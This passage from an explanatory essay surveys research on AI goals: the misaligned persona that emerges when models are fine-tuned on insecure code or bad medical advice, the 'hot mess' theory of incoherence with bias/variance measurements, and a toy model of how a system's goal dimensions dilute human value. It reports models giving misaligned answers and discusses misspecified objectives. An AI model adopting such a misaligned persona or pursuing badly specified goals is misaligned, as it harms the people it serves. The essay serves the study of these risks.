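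Removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the method didn't isolate the unwanted part. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, report further complications in models from the same family. They describe the misaligned character as a structured set of partly shared directions rather than a single axis. On insecure code, training relatively few parameters produced 3.4 per cent misaligned answers in a 32-billion-parameter model, whereas training the whole model produced 0.3 per cent. When they trained a model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the misaligned direction, misaligned answers rose from about 24 to about 50 per cent.

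The number of directions that control bad behaviour, and the effect of suppressing them, therefore depend on the model, the data and the training method. These studies also looked only for behaviour that people already recognise as bad, so we can infer little from the short list of known directions about how many goal dimensions remain unknown.

### No stable goals

Sohl-Dickstein doubts that smarter systems will have a consistent set of goals, whether large or small. In 2023 he proposed the hot mess theory, which predicts that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. People, for example, are very intelligent but change their minds, pursue incompatible aims and sabotage their own plans.

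He tested the idea informally with 14 scientists he knew. Some of them listed 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five then ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, which he explained partly as how well a single fixed utility function accounts for behaviour. Within each group of living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

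Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot study. It measures opinions, and the raters disagreed widely about coherence. He also points out that people may find the aims of more intelligent agents harder to understand. A crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but we understand less of what it does. The same problem makes it hard to tell a system with many stable goals from one with none. An observer who knows only ten of a system's 1,000 goal dimensions will see it make choices for no apparent reason.

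He and others later measured inconsistency more directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. The researchers define incoherence as the share of total error that comes from variance.

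The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The models were more incoherent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could have been because longer tasks are harder, so the researchers also compared repeated attempts at the same task. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than usual were much more incoherent, although their average success was similar.

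Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than small ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

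This may be compatible with the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. A forced choice between two outcomes takes one short answer, while Hägele and colleagues found the most incoherence in long chains of reasoning and action. The same model could rank outcomes consistently and still pursue its top-ranked outcome erratically.

A model can be more incoherent than another and still behave less erratically, because incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, while a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2. Incoherence rises from 40 to 67 per cent, even though variance halves and total error falls from 10 to 3.

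Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced systems to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of the wrong goal. But they make an exception for badly specified objectives, which include those that omit goal dimensions. Part of bias comes from the difference between the training objective and what the designers intended. They believe this part was negligible in their tasks, most of which have clear right answers. They worry that this part will dominate when the objective is badly specified, because the other sources of error shrink as models improve.

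Even a very incoherent system can do consistent damage if it acts often enough. Suppose each choice by a content recommender lowers well-being by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1. For a single choice, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is 1, so incoherence is 99 per cent. Over 10,000 independent choices, the expected total loss is 1,000, with a standard deviation of only 100, so incoherence for the total is about 1 per cent. Hägele and colleagues' results show that errors within a long task don't cancel out in this way, but errors in separate tasks for different users may.

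### Sharing 100 units

Suppose a system has a fixed set of goal dimensions. Would the number of dimensions matter to people? Imagine that the system can divide 100 units of a resource among dimensions. People care about ten of them, and the value they get is the sum of the square roots of the amounts in those ten. The best outcome for people is 10 units in each of the ten, for a total value of 31.6.

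A system with 1,000 dimensions, including all ten of the human ones, maximises its own sum of square roots by putting 0.1 units into each. The human dimensions then contribute 3.16, which is 10 per cent of the best outcome. A system whose only dimensions are nine of the ten human ones puts 11.1 units into each. The human dimensions then contribute 30, or 95 per cent of the best outcome, even though this system omits one that people care about.

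This comparison depends on whether people can make up for a loss in one dimension with gains in the others. In the table, the systems' choices stay the same, but the rule for combining the ten dimensions into human value changes. Each figure is a share of the best outcome people could get under that rule.

| System's dimensions | Human dimensions included | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Product of square roots |
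|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 32% | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 100% | 95% | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 10% | One ten-billionth |

If value is a plain sum of the dimensions, they are perfect substitutes, so people lose nothing when the system ignores one. If value is a product, it is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, and a system with nine of the ten dimensions is as bad as one with none. In this case the system with 1,000 dimensions does better than the others, but only barely.

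When value is a sum of square roots, the share that people get has a simple formula. If a system gives equal weight to n dimensions, k of which are among the h human ones, the share is

k/√(n × h).

With complete overlap, people's share halves each time the number of the system's dimensions quadruples. Extra dimensions therefore dilute human value gradually, but if k is zero, the share is zero for any n.

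If the weights differ, the share equals the cosine of the angle between the system's list of weights and the human list. If the system with 1,000 dimensions gives each human dimension ten times the weight of each of the others, people's share rises from 10 to 71 per cent, although the number of dimensions hasn't changed. At 100 times the weight, it is over 99 per cent. Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation of slightly wrong values produces a worthless world, but he makes a similar allowance for systems that give non-trivial weight to exactly the right values.

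That exception holds only if the system's own goals have diminishing returns. If the system maximised a plain sum of its 1,000 features, a tiny extra weight on one of them would lead it to put all 100 units into that feature, and it would act like the paperclip maximiser despite having 1,000 goal dimensions.

The amount of resources matters too. If the system with 1,000 dimensions increased the total from 100 units to 10,000, it would put 10 units into each dimension. People would still get only 10 per cent of what had become possible, but they would be as well off as in the best outcome with 100 units. If they needed at least 1 unit in each dimension to survive, the increase would keep them alive. The increase would not help people whose value is a product and whose tenth dimension the system ignores.

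The example also depends on the dimensions competing for resources. A system could care about many extra features without leaving people worse off if the same resources served both those features and what people value. But even one extra dimension could do great harm if the system valued the opposite of something people value.

To predict how a system's goals will affect people, a designer needs to know which human dimensions the goals include, how heavily each is weighted, and whether people would trade some of one dimension for more of another. If most human dimensions can substitute for each other, she should worry more about heavily weighted extra goals that use up resources. If some are irreplaceable, she should first look for human dimensions the system lacks. She can't find out which column of the table applies to a dimension she hasn't thought of.
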